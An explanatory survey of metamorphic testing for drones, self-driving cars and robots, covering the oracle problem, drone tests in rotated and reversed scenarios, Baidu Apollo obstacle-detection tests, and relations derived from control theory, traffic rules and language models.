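# Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Systems: Comparing Equivalent Scenarios and Investigating Outliers

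## Testing without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing is a method for testing software when nobody knows in advance what the correct output is. The tester runs the same program two or more times on inputs that differ in a known way, and checks whether the outputs match or differ as they should. Three computer scientists in Australia and Hong Kong proposed it in 1998 for ordinary programs such as search routines and equation solvers. Testers have since applied it to compilers and search engines and, more recently, to self-driving cars, drones and robots.

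For example, a drone flies past some obstacles in a simulator and lands. The tester then rotates the entire simulated world by 90 degrees and repeats the flight. The second flight path should be the first one rotated by 90 degrees, which the tester can check without knowing the ideal path. If it isn't, the tester has something to investigate.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an input and a way to judge whether the output is correct. Software engineers call the latter a test oracle. It can be a table of known answers, a trusted older program, a written specification, or a person looking at a screen. Most testing techniques assume that the tester has an oracle, an assumption Elaine Weyuker challenged in her 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it or if using one would be impractical, a situation testers now call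 the oracle problem. The label is a little misleading, since testers can still run such a program, but without a way to judge its output, they can easily spot only crashes.

In route-finding, for example, to confirm by brute force that a program has returned the shortest path, a tester would have to compare it with every other path. In their review *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) point out that the number of possible paths between two points in a network grows exponentially with the size of the network.

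The problem is worse for autonomous systems, where the difficulty goes beyond computing time. *AutoMT* (2025), which presents a framework that uses language models to automate driving tests, observes that real traffic is too varied for anyone to enumerate the expected outcomes. Even a single scene seldom has only one right answer. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, give the example of a robot in a crowded space, which may choose among several equally valid paths. They add that human experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in a novel situation, and that it is generally infeasible to write every nuance of safe behaviour into fixed rules.

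Testers do have partial oracles. Almost everyone would count a collision as a failure, and a simulator can detect one automatically. But a car that brakes hard for no reason on an empty road passes this check because it hits nothing. In July 2026, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* still described the oracle problem as a major bottleneck in validating such systems.

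### The 1998 proposal

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) complained that testers learned nothing more from a test once it had passed. They suggested assuming that the program still contains an error even when its output looks correct, and using the input and output of the last test to build the next one.

One of their examples is a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. They gave it these three:

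- x + 2y + 3z = 1
- 2x + 2y + 3z = 1
- 3x + 3y + 3z = 1

The program returned x = 0, y = 0, z = 1/3, which substituting the values back into the equations confirms is correct. The order of the equations cannot affect the solution, yet when the second and third were swapped, the program reported that there was no solution. The cause was a badly initialised variable in the step that picks which row to work from next. Checking the first answer would never have exposed this bug, because that answer was correct.

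Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, trace the use of identities as checks to work on numerical programs and fault tolerance that predates the 1998 report. They credit the report with generalising the idea from identities to relations of any type, including inequalities.

The later review by Chen and colleagues gives the formal version. Let f be the function that the program P should compute. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f that connects two or more inputs with their outputs:

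R(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

"Necessary" means that the property follows logically from what f is. The tester chooses such a relation and runs P on one or more source test cases, x₁ to xₖ. The tester then constructs the follow-up test cases, xₖ₊₁ to xₙ, using the source outputs too if the relation calls for them, and runs P on those. The source and follow-up cases together form a metamorphic group. Finally, the tester substitutes the actual outputs of P for those of f in the relation and checks whether it holds. A group for which it does not hold is a violation. The method works without an oracle because the tester never needs to know f(x) for any particular x.

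### A worked example

The sine function is the usual illustration. For any angle x, sin(x) = sin(180° − x). Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004), in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, take 57.3° as the source case and suppose that a program returns 0.8415. Without tables or a second program, a tester cannot easily tell whether that is right. The follow-up case is 180° − 57.3° = 122.7°, for which the program returns 0.8402. The two results should be equal, but they differ by 0.0013, which is too much to be rounding error in the fourth decimal place, so the program is faulty.

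Another program might compute the sine correctly and then multiply it by 1.01. It would return 0.8499 for both 57.3° and 122.7°. Both answers are wrong, but the relation still holds because the error affects both runs equally.

A different relation would reveal the error in this second program. A correct sine satisfies sin²(x) + sin²(90° − x) = 1, but the program's outputs give 1.0201. Checking that no output exceeds 1 would also reveal the error, since the program returns 1.01 for 90°. However, that check is not a metamorphic relation, because it concerns one input at a time and a metamorphic relation has to connect at least two.

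Chen and colleagues describe a real trial in which the results depended heavily on the choice of relation and source case. Testers without an oracle often use special values for which they know the answer, but a faulty sine program gave correct results for all five that the researchers tried: 0°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 90°. They then used the same five angles as source cases for ten different relations, and half of the fifty combinations produced violations. A relation combining three angles was violated every time, while sin(x) = sin(180° − x) was violated for two of the five angles. (It could not be violated at 90°, because 180° − 90° is also 90° and the program repeats the same calculation.) Two relations were never violated, including sin²(x) + sin²(90° − x) = 1, which does expose the program with the factor of 1.01.

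### What a violation proves

Correct outputs cannot violate a valid relation, so a violation means that at least one output in the group is wrong. The tester cannot tell from the violation alone which outputs are wrong, or how many. In the first sine program, 0.8415 is right and 0.8402 is wrong, but a tester can only establish this by looking up the sine of 57.3°, that is, by using an oracle.

Satisfying a relation proves much less, as the factor of 1.01 shows. Metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and Chen and colleagues note in their review that even a complete set, which would be unrealistic to assemble, might not be equivalent to an oracle. In practice, a few good relations can come close. In an experiment on six programs cited in the review, an average of three to six diverse relations per program was enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that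 an oracle could have detected. However, most experiments of this kind used small or medium-sized programs, so the figure does not show how many relations a driving system would need.

All of this assumes that the relation is valid. The relation for the sine is a theorem, but one for a car or a drone is usually the tester's judgement, and the tester may have overlooked a legitimate reason for the behaviour to change. A violation may then come from a mistake in the relation rather than a fault in the software.

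### Modules and the closed loop

A sine program takes a number and returns a number. An autonomous vehicle does something more involved, many times a second. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, describe the common design as four modules in a chain:

- Perception takes in sensor data, such as camera images and the distance measurements of a laser scanner, and puts out a box around each object that it detects.
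- Prediction extends the movement of each detected object a short way into the future.
- Planning computes a path for the vehicle itself, as a series of points to pass through.
- Control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brake.

Some systems, called end-to-end systems, replace the whole chain with a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving actions. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 testers and researchers, of whom 80% worked on modular systems and 20% on end-to-end ones.

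The vehicle operates in a closed loop, where each action changes the next observation. Carrying out a command changes the vehicle's position slightly, which changes the next camera image and everything the modules compute from it. Other road users may also react. A small difference early in a run can therefore grow into a large one. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, saw this with two simulated drones on crossing routes, where a tiny delay at take-off had a major influence on the rest of the flight.

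Module-level testing breaks the feedback loop between the vehicle's actions and its sensor input by running one part of the system by itself, often on recorded data. For example, perception processes a stored camera image, then the same image with artificial rain, and the tester compares the two lists of detected objects. If perception misses a car in one recorded frame, the next frame stays the same. In system-level testing, the complete software drives a vehicle, usually in a simulator, so a missed car may lead to late braking and a quite different view a second later.

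Both individual modules and whole systems can be tested with recorded data or in a simulator. For example, feeding stored images to an end-to-end network tests an entire driving system, although the network's outputs don't affect the images it receives next. This is called offline testing. In online testing, the loop is closed, so the system's outputs affect its later inputs. Liao and colleagues found in their survey that 55% of respondents did offline testing and 74% did online testing, with some doing both. The professionals they consulted valued offline testing for controlled and reproducible experiments.

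It would be convenient if results at one level carried over to the other. Wang and colleagues checked this on Pylot, an open driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They took 100 scenarios in which the car had driven normally, added random noise to the output of one module at a time, and counted how often the run then failed. They ran each experiment three times. The averages were:

| Disturbed output | Mild noise | Moderate noise | Extreme noise |
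|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (size or position of boxes) | 3% of runs failed (noise up to 10%) | 6% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
| Prediction (points on others' paths) | 1% (0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| Planning (points on own path) | 3% (0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

The rest of the system compensates for most module errors. A perception module that misses a distant car violates a sensible metamorphic relation, but the drive may still go well.

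The reverse problem is that many failures of the whole system are not caused by a single module. The same researchers ran two existing tools that search for dangerous scenarios. An error in one module alone did not explain 47 of the 98 collisions found with one tool, or 190 of the 265 found with the other. Testing each module separately would be a poor way to find these collisions.

Metamorphic testing involves a trade-off between testing a single module on recorded data and testing the whole system. A violation in a module is easy to reproduce and narrows down where the fault lies, but it may not matter on the road. A violation in the whole system concerns behaviour that people care about, but any module could be at fault. The simulator adds further doubt, and *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists the gap between simulated and real driving among the problems of system-level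 testing.

### From a pair of runs to a family

When two runs disagree, the tester cannot tell which one is wrong, but more runs help. The program returned 0.8415 for 57.3° and 0.8402 for 122.7°. The sine repeats every 360°, so 417.3° and 482.7° must have the same sine as well. If the program returns 0.8415 for both, three of the six pairs of angles disagree, and all three include 122.7°. The tester still has no oracle, but the result for 122.7° is the obvious one to investigate first.

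A metamorphic relation is defined over two or more inputs, so a test can compare a family of equivalent scenarios. For a vehicle, the family might be one junction, with the same traffic, laid out at a dozen compass headings. The behaviour that most runs share replaces the expected answer that nobody could write down, and a run that differs from it by more than an agreed tolerance is an outlier.

The majority of results can be wrong. The program with the factor of 1.01 returns 0.8499 for all four angles, so it produces no outlier. A drone that passed dangerously close to a wall at every heading would also produce no outlier.

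## Drone tests in rotated and shifted surroundings

The idea of flying a drone through equivalent scenarios grew out of work on a database. NASA's Data Access Toolkit lets analysts query a large store of telemetry, the measurements that spacecraft and other equipment transmit. An analyst who doesn't know the data can't tell whether an answer is right. In *Metamorphic model-based testing applied on NASA DAT*, Lindvall, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) dealt with this by sending the toolkit different queries that should return the same data. For example, a request for one hour of readings should return the same data as two requests that each cover half of that hour.

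To produce many such queries, they used model-based testing, in which the tester writes a compact description of the possible tests, called a test model, and a program generates the individual tests from it. In *Agile metamorphic model-based testing* (Lindvall, Ganesan and colleagues, 2016), each test model encoded one or more equivalences between queries.

In *Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Lindvall, Porter and colleagues (2017) then applied the approach to a simulated drone. Each test model encoded a scenario in which the drone had to navigate around stationary obstacles, and the software automatically generated variants of that scenario.

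### The same obstacles at another heading

The researchers created variants by rotating the simulated world, shifting it, and changing the formation of the obstacles, and required the drone to behave consistently across them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues explain in *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use* that rotation preserves all distances and relative positions, so a drone flying north should behave much as it does flying south.

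Rotation makes a good test because it changes the numbers in the software's calculations without changing the drone's task. Suppose the drone starts at the origin of a map, facing an obstacle 10 metres to the north at coordinates (0, 10). Rotating the whole scene a quarter turn clockwise moves the obstacle to (10, 0). Shifting the original scene 500 metres east instead puts the drone at (500, 0) and the obstacle at (500, 10). In all three cases, the obstacle is 10 metres straight ahead of the drone.

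Unlike a rotation or shift, a new formation of obstacles gives the drone a new task, so its path may legitimately change. The test can then check only for looser consistency, such as whether the drone still avoids the obstacles and lands. The new formation can also serve as a source scenario for more rotations and shifts.

The drone did not always behave consistently. In some variants it flew straight into an obstacle and crashed. Lindvall and colleagues traced one fault to the sense-and-avoid algorithm, which detects obstacles and steers the drone around them. The algorithm malfunctioned when certain numerical values came up.

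In a made-up example, an algorithm computes the slope of the line to an obstacle by dividing the north–south distance by the east–west distance. This works at most headings, but when the obstacle is exactly north, the east–west distance is zero and the division fails. A tester who flew the drone only at headings where the calculation works would never see the fault, however many obstacles the scene contained.

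Geometric changes have also exposed faults in quite different software. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that engineers at Adobe presented independently at the same 2017 workshop. The engineers tested a service that fits statistical models to time series of marketing data. They treated each series as a shape on a graph, transformed the shape, and checked that the fitted model changed in the same way. Even with very simple source cases, they found three previously unknown bugs.

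### The sun that stayed put

The drone's second fault appeared only after hundreds of tests at different rotations. In some of them the drone had trouble landing. The researchers had rotated every object in the simulated world except the sun, so at some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad and interfered with the drone's vision system. They solved the problem with a vision sensor that was less sensitive to changes in lighting.

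Strictly speaking, the tests were wrong because they rotated everything except the sun. From the drone's point of view, this has the same effect as moving only the sun. The flights therefore differed in lighting as well as heading, so the scenarios were not equivalent as intended.

Lindvall and colleagues could have corrected the test by rotating the sun as well. If the original scene had no shadow on the pad, the landing problems would then have vanished from the results, but the drone would still have been unable to land in a shadow. This matters outdoors, where the sun does not turn with the drone's flight plan. The violations came from a mistake in the test but also revealed a real weakness in the drone, which a tester who only corrected the test would miss.

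It is less clear how the researchers compared the flights. Zhou and colleagues use the standard terms of metamorphic testing, describing a source scenario and a follow-up scenario made by rotating it. These terms could describe either checking each variant against the original or looking for outliers among hundreds of headings. *Automated Specification Extraction and Testing of Autonomous Systems*, a summary of a drone-testing project that used the same approach, mentions only that metamorphic testing flags unstable or unsafe behaviour, which saves testers from investigating every output by hand.

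The number of headings mattered whichever method the researchers used, because two flights would have exposed the landing fault only if one of them happened to put the pad in shadow.

The two faults are good evidence that rotation can expose real defects in a drone's software, at least in a simulator. They give little indication of how many defects rotation would miss. To measure a detection rate, the researchers would have had to plant known faults in the software and count how many the relations revealed.

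### The same route in reverse

The 2017 study was a major motivation for Adigun and colleagues, who followed its suggestions to try more relations and to use other drones as moving obstacles. They worked in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with the open-source autopilot ArduPilot running on an ordinary computer instead of drone hardware. The drones generally flew at 1 metre per second, 2 metres above the ground, between points 100 metres apart. A laser scanner measured the distance to objects all around each drone, but only in one horizontal plane.

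The avoidance software used the potential field method, which treats each obstacle as a source of repulsion. Let r be the distance from the drone to the obstacle, r₀ the distance at which avoidance begins, and k a scaling constant. The repulsive potential U is then:

U = ½k(1/r − 1/r₀)² if r < r₀, and U = 0 otherwise.

The repulsion grows steeply near the obstacle. With r₀ set to 10 metres, the potential is 81 times as high at 1 metre as at 5 metres.

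The researchers defined four relations and gave formulas for two. In both, the follow-up test reverses the source flight. For a flight x, let a(x) be the number of avoidance manoeuvres, d(x) the distance flown in metres and t(x) the time taken in seconds.

- **R₁** concerns one drone and a route with obstacles. Flight x₁ goes from A to B and flight x₂ from B to A. The relation holds if a(x₁) ≥ 1 and a(x₂) ≥ 1.
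- **R₂** concerns two drones on separate routes without obstacles. In x₃ both fly outward, and in x₄ both fly back. The relation holds if, for each drone, a(x₃) = a(x₄) = 0, the distances d(x₃) and d(x₄) differ by no more than Δd, and the times t(x₃) and t(x₄) differ by no more than Δt.

R₁ is a very weak relation. It covers two flights, as a metamorphic relation must, but its condition can be checked on each flight separately. A tester could confirm that the drone avoided something on the way out without flying it back. Only R₂ compares a quantity from one flight with the same quantity from another.

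### Twelve manoeuvres out, six back

In 15 executions with obstacles, the drone most often made about 12 avoidance manoeuvres from A to B and about 6 from B to A. In one logged run, it flew 190 metres in 252 seconds on the way out and 127 metres in 76 seconds on the way back. R₁ held despite this difference because the drone made at least one manoeuvre in each direction. The researchers learned of the difference from their logs.

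Both counts were higher than the number of obstacles because avoidance begins at a fixed distance from an obstacle. This distance has to be large enough for a drone at full speed to brake in time, but it is needlessly large once the drone has slowed down beside an obstacle. The drone backs away until it is out of range, turns towards its target, comes within range again and repeats the process. The software therefore counts several manoeuvres as the drone zigzags round the obstacle.

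Adigun and colleagues had originally planned a stricter version of R₁:

a(x₁) = a(x₂)

They dropped it while still designing the tests. The avoidance algorithm may take the drone round an obstacle by a different path in each direction, especially if the obstacle is asymmetrical, so the counts can differ even when the drone behaves correctly.

Their reasoning is sound. Rotating the whole world keeps the obstacles in the same order and at the same angles relative to the drone, whereas reversing the route makes the drone meet the last obstacle first, and from behind. The drone's software reacts to whatever the scanner detects at each moment, so it won't necessarily take the same route in reverse. By contrast, a program that computes the shortest path through a network of two-way links should return the same length in both directions, which Zhou and colleagues use as a standard example of a metamorphic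 relation.

Still, the choice had a drawback. The equality relation was invalid as a requirement, but with typical counts of 12 and 6, most executions would have violated it, and the tester would have had to ask why. Part of the explanation was the zigzag, which the researchers describe as a weakness that severely compromises the drone's efficiency.

Many possible relations are stricter than "at least one" but looser than "equal". One might allow the longer flight to take up to twice as long as the shorter one, for example. The logged run, with flights of 252 and 76 seconds, would have violated that relation. The factor of two would need a justification. Adigun and colleagues suggest stricter expectations about the number of manoeuvres once the avoidance software is reliable.

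### A seven-second delay

R₂ was violated only once, even when the researchers varied the speed and other settings. One drone took a few seconds to register that it had reached its waypoint, the point it was supposed to fly to, and the durations of the two flights differed by about 7 seconds, which exceeded the tolerance Δt of 3 seconds. The researchers attributed the delay to simple overload. They raised Δt to 10 seconds, kept Δd at 1 metre, and saw no more violations.

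This may well have been reasonable, because they measured wall-clock time rather than simulated time, and a busy computer could lengthen a flight without any fault in the drone's software. On a flight of 100 metres at 1 metre per second, 10 seconds is about a tenth of the flight time.

But they chose the new tolerance after seeing the violation it would allow. A fault that delayed the drone by 7 seconds would now also pass. Repeating the test on a less heavily loaded computer, or measuring simulated time, would have been a better way to check whether overload caused the violation. Small delays could also be harmful in this system, as the drones on crossing routes had shown.

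The other conditions in R₂ were less strict than they appear. The drones flew about 25 metres apart, and in some tests avoidance began at 12 metres. Adigun and colleagues describe this as leaving 1 metre to spare, which is 25 metres minus 12 for each drone. By their formula, however, a drone reacts only when the obstacle is within 12 metres, so the gap between the drones would have had to shrink by about 13 metres before either manoeuvred.

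The distance condition could also have missed a drone that strayed. Suppose a drone veers steadily off a 100-metre route until it is 5 metres to one side at the halfway point, then flies straight to the target. It covers 2 × √(50² + 5²) ≈ 100.5 metres, which is within the 1-metre tolerance of a straight flight. Comparing the shapes of the two paths would reveal the detour. Adigun and colleagues propose this for future work and note that Lindvall and colleagues had done something similar.

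### An early landing and a fire truck

Some faults found in these tests were obvious from a single flight. On some flights, the drone avoided an obstacle, suddenly began registering waypoints as reached when it was nowhere near them, and landed. The researchers first examined the function that checks whether the drone has reached a waypoint, and it seemed to work. To their surprise, changing the control loop's rate partly fixed the problem.

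They then consulted one of the developers of the navigation software, who suspected a conflict between the avoidance algorithm, which directed the drone away from the obstacle, and the waypoint instruction, which directed it to keep going forward. He recommended suspending the pursuit of waypoints during avoidance. After the researchers made this change, they could not reproduce the bug. That supports the developer's explanation, although an intermittent bug that responds to changes in timing can also disappear for other reasons.

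The scanner caused a different problem. One obstacle was a fire truck with a folded ladder on its roof. If the drone flew at ladder height, the scanner's horizontal beams could miss the wider body of the truck below, and the drone could come close enough to touch the truck with its legs. This happened twice. R₁ does not detect this problem, because a drone that steers round the ladder and scrapes the truck has still made an avoidance manoeuvre.

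Metamorphic testing clearly taught the researchers a great deal about the system, as they say, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from the relations and how much from flying the drone many times and reading the logs. They did not run the same number of flights without the relations for comparison, or plant faults to see which ones the relations would catch. As in the 2017 study, all the tests ran in a simulator.

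### Two drones in each other's way

For one of the other relations, the researchers sent two identical drones from different starting points towards the same target. They expected both to dodge, and the drones never collided. But sometimes both kept dodging in the same direction and moved further and further from the target. One run lasted more than 13 minutes, while most of the others took between one and three.

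The two drones usually took almost the same time within a run. Both were late in the 13-minute run, so a relation that compared one drone with the other could have held even there. The delay is noticeable only in comparison with other runs.

Those other runs repeated the same scenario, with nothing rotated, shifted or reversed. Adigun and colleagues were surprised at how random the drones' behaviour was under identical control. If a tester had flown this scenario once, rotated it and flown it again, the flight time could have gone from one minute to three even if the rotation had no effect.

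## Defining relations for vehicles and robots

The relations in the drone tests ranged from a loose "behave consistently" to an exact 3-second limit on the difference in flight time. A computer can check thousands of runs only after the tester defines when a relation applies, what changes between runs and how the outputs should compare.

### The parts of a relation

Most relations for vehicles and robots have three parts:

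- The precondition describes the scenarios to which the relation applies.
- The input change turns a source scenario into a follow-up scenario.
- The output relation specifies how the two behaviours should compare.

For example, a car approaches a junction (the precondition). The tester adds a red light (the input change), and the car should go more slowly than it did without the light (the output relation). *AutoMT* introduces these three parts of every relation with the words "Given", "When" and "Then", a format that programmers already use to describe tests.

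The precondition is the easiest part of a relation to forget. Zhou and colleagues point out that swapping the start and destination preserves the length of the best route only if there are no one-way streets. A tester who ignored one-way streets would report many violations in a city centre, even if the planner worked perfectly.

In some relations, the second input depends on the first output, so the relation can't be separated into a change of input and a comparison of outputs. Zhou and colleagues searched Google Maps for cafés near one café, chose a café from the results, and searched again from there to see whether the first café appeared. The relation failed for 27% of the pairs they tried in London and 5% in Hong Kong. A tester can check a robot's route planner in a similar way by planning a route from A to C, picking a point B on it, and planning again from B to C. If the first route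 was the shortest possible, the new one should be exactly as long as the part of the first route from B to C.

### Four kinds of output relation

Let s be a scenario, g a change to it, and f(s) the resulting behaviour. The simplest relation is invariance, where the change should make no difference:

f(g·s) = f(s)

If a tester rotates the whole world, including the car, the car's steering angle and braking should stay the same, because both are relative to the car.

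Under equivariance, the behaviour should change in the same way as the scenario:

f(g·s) = g·f(s)

Suppose a drone flies around an obstacle through the map points (0, 0), (1, 5) and (0, 10). Rotating the world a quarter turn clockwise moves every point (x, y) to (y, −x), so the drone should then fly through (0, 0), (5, −1) and (10, 0).

The right formula for a rotated scenario depends on what the tester records. Steering angles should be invariant (unchanged by the rotation), while paths on a map should be equivariant (rotated by the same angle). A tester who required the map path to stay the same would see a violation at almost every heading, even if the vehicle drove correctly.

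Mirroring a scene swaps left and right, so a robot in an empty hall should steer by the same angle in the opposite direction: f(g·s) = −f(s). On a public road, however, mirroring puts the car on the wrong side, so good driving software may well behave differently.

Often a tester knows only the direction in which the behaviour should change. At night, for example, a car should not go faster than it would by day. If v is its speed, the relation is:

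v(g·s) ≤ v(s)

Testers don't have to decide how much slower the car should go at night, but a car that drives at the same speed by day and night always passes, even if that speed is dangerous in the dark.

Inclusion applies when the output is a set, such as the obstacles that a perception module detects. If O(s) is that set and g adds irrelevant data, every obstacle detected before should still be there:

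O(s) ⊆ O(g·s)

Besides a tolerance, the tester needs a way to measure the difference between two behaviours. Measuring it takes some care when the behaviours are whole paths, such as the robot arm movements in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026).

### Symmetry as a pattern

Inventing relations one at a time is slow, so researchers look for abstract patterns from which a tester can derive many relations. Zhou and colleagues propose a very general pattern, symmetry, which they define as the existence of different viewpoints from which a system appears the same. Examples include rotating a drone's world and sorting a shop's products by price, where ascending and descending order should list the same products.

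Zhou and colleagues also describe a pattern for the input alone, called "change direction", in which the tester reverses anything in the input that has a direction. When Google Maps gave a needlessly long route between two points three feet apart, swapping the points revealed the shortcut. A person would notice the absurd route anyway, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a delivery robot would follow it.

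A pattern can suggest relations that are not valid. Adigun and colleagues' rejected relation, which required a drone to make the same number of avoidance manoeuvres in both directions, also fits the "change direction" pattern.

### Vanishing obstacles in Baidu Apollo

In the best-known inclusion test, from 2018, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun tested how Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, detects obstacles from LiDAR data. A LiDAR is a laser scanner that produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Apollo first used a detailed map to discard all points outside the drivable area, such as those from buildings and trees. A neural network then grouped the remaining points into obstacles, and another step drew a box around each one.

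Apollo was supposed to discard points outside the drivable area, so adding a few more there should not have stopped it from detecting an obstacle on the road. The resulting inclusion relation is O ⊆ O′, where O is the set of obstacles detected in the original data and O′ is the set detected after adding the points.

Zhou and Sun used data that Baidu's engineers recorded in real traffic in September 2017. For each of three noise levels, they picked 1,000 frames at random and ran the detector on each frame with and without the extra points.

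| Random points added outside the drivable area | Frame pairs | Pairs with fewer obstacles after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the highest noise level added less than 1%. In one pair, a pedestrian vanished after the researchers added just ten points. In another, adding 1,000 points made three cars vanish.

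For convenience, Zhou and Sun compared only the numbers of obstacles, counting a violation if O contained more than O′. This check is weaker than the inclusion relation. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian and a car in the original frame, then the same car and a non-existent cyclist in the altered one. The missing pedestrian violates inclusion, but the check misses it because both frames have two detected obstacles. The check never reports a violation when inclusion holds, because an O′ that includes everything in O must be at least as large. The percentages in the table are therefore minimum violation rates for the inclusion relation.

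These figures are not necessarily rates of missed pedestrians and cars. Some of the vanished obstacles may have been false detections in the original frame, which the relation cannot distinguish from real ones. Zhou and Sun also left out Apollo's tracker, which follows objects from one frame to the next and might have kept track of an obstacle that went undetected in a single frame.

Still, Baidu's Apollo team confirmed the error nine days after the researchers reported it, and suggested retraining the network with altered data. The figures describe software from 2017 and 2018, so they don't show how Apollo performs today. The relation is still useful, and it is hard to dispute because it came directly from Baidu's description of what the software was supposed to do.

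### Relations from control theory

Few driving tests have such a clear specification. Relations can also come from the assumptions engineers made when they designed the system. *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the software that makes a machine follow a requested movement, such as a drone's changes of altitude.

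Engineers often design this software as if the machine's response were linear and did not depend on when the request arrives. Let r(t) be the requested position at time t, and G[r] the movement that the machine actually makes. The assumption implies three relations:

- **Addition:** the response to two requests added together is the sum of the separate responses, G[r₁ + r₂] = G[r₁] + G[r₂].
- **Scaling:** multiplying the request by a constant α multiplies the response by α, so G[α·r] = α·G[r].
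- **Time shift:** making the same request later produces the same response, later by the same amount.

For example, if a drone instructed to rise 0.2 metres briefly reaches 0.22 metres, it should briefly reach 0.44 metres when instructed to rise 0.4. These relations predict the whole movement, including its imperfections. Mandrioli and colleagues call the distance between the predicted and actual movements the falsification degree.

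Engineers more commonly measure the control error, the average distance between the requested and actual positions, but this can miss important differences. Mandrioli and colleagues compared two versions of a simulated altitude controller, one of which never quite reached the requested height in a simple test. On a more irregular request, both had a control error of 0.23.

To find revealing requests, the researchers used genetic programming, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates. Each candidate specified how to add, scale and shift simple requests. The search rewarded a high falsification degree but heavily penalised large control errors. Without the penalty, it would have favoured requests that nobody expects the machine to follow. For a small drone, the limit was an average error of 15 centimetres.

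The researchers tried this on simulations of the drone, a car engine and a light aircraft. In all three, the search found significantly better tests than random generation. Over ten repetitions, the drone strayed on average about 17 centimetres from the predicted movement (the falsification degree) and about 16 centimetres from the requested one (the control error).

A violation shows that the machine has left the range in which the engineers' mathematical guarantees apply, which is useful to know but may not be a fault. Motors have a maximum thrust, so every real drone violates the scaling relation if α is large enough. Scaling also magnifies noise. A harmless deviation of 1 centimetre, multiplied by 2,000, becomes a predicted deviation of 20 metres, so Mandrioli and colleagues had to cap α.

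These relations suit any machine whose controller is based on linear theory, whether it flies or drives. They are no use for deciding whether a car should brake for a pedestrian, because nobody designs that decision to be linear.

### Relations from traffic rules

Testers have mostly relied on experts for such decisions. In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) criticized earlier work for covering only a small set of relations. In 2025, the AutoMT team reviewed three earlier projects and could extract only nine generally applicable relations. These involved adding road users, traffic lights or signs, or changing the scene to rain, snow or night.

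AutoMT derives its relations from traffic rules instead, using language models at several stages:

1. Three language models each convert a traffic rule into a Given-When-Then relation, choosing from a fixed list of road types, changes and expected behaviours. Two driving experts helped to compile the list.
2. Another model call answers three yes-or-no questions about each candidate, such as whether the rule supports it. The best candidate goes into a database.
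3. A model that can process images describes a recorded driving scene, including the weather, the type of road and nearby objects. AutoMT adds the car's recorded speed and steering.
4. A further model call picks a relation that fits the scene, preferring those it has used least.
5. Image-editing software adds the object or changes the weather, and a video generator turns the edited image into a short clip.

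The developers applied this to 38 German and 72 Californian rules. Three experts in metamorphic testing then rated how well the relations matched the rules. They agreed or strongly agreed that they matched in 93.3% of ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. The experts were much less consistent with one another about the German rules, perhaps because of translation problems and unfamiliar signs.

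The offline tests used recorded scenes from the two regions to check six neural networks that predict a car's speed and steering from images. The developers compared AutoMT with the nine expert relations and with two simpler ways of prompting a language model.

| Source of relations | Valid follow-up tests, Germany | Valid follow-up tests, California | Violation rates across networks and regions |
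|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoMT* | 41% | 48% | 9–28% |
| Nine expert relations | 50% | 39% | 5–16% |
| Language model without traffic rules | 36% | 32% | 6–13% |
| Language model with traffic rules but no fixed list | 32% | 20% | 4–16% |

AutoMT had the highest violation rate for every network in both regions. Its largest lead was 14.28 percentage points over the expert relations and 20.55 points, the headline figure, over a simpler language-model method. One likely reason is that its valid tests were more varied, with 46 different changes compared with nine for the experts.

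More than half of AutoMT's follow-up tests were invalid, mostly because the edited image did not show the intended change. The expert relations had the same problem. Giving a language model the traffic rules without the fixed list made the problem worse, because the model wrote relations too detailed for the image editor to carry out. These results depend on the image editors and language models of the time, such as GPT-4o, and better ones should produce more usable tests.

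### Relations proposed by language models

A tester can also ask a language model for relations directly, without starting from a rulebook. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, evaluated relations that GPT-4 had produced, including some for an automated parking function. GPT-4's suggested changes included reordering the parking spots and changing the weather.

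Reordering may change which spot the software chooses if two spots are equally good and it takes the first one on its list. The relation is valid only if one spot is clearly the best, or if the tester compares the quality of the chosen spots instead of their positions.

Human experts can catch such problems. In *Enhancing autonomous driving simulations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a customised version of ChatGPT propose relations from established patterns, which specialists refined before any test ran. The resulting tests uncovered four significant defects, all in the CARLA simulator. This is good evidence that the relations can expose software faults, but it does not show how well they test driving decisions.

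### When correct driving violates a relation

Many driving relations seem to be expectations about what a sensible driver usually does rather than necessary properties, and exceptions to some of them are easy to find.

A car can obey the law and still violate the relation that it should not go faster at night. For example, the speed limit outside a school might be 30 km/h during school hours and 50 km/h at other times. If the source scenario takes place at ten in the morning and the follow-up at ten in the evening, on the same empty road, the car may legally go faster in the follow-up.

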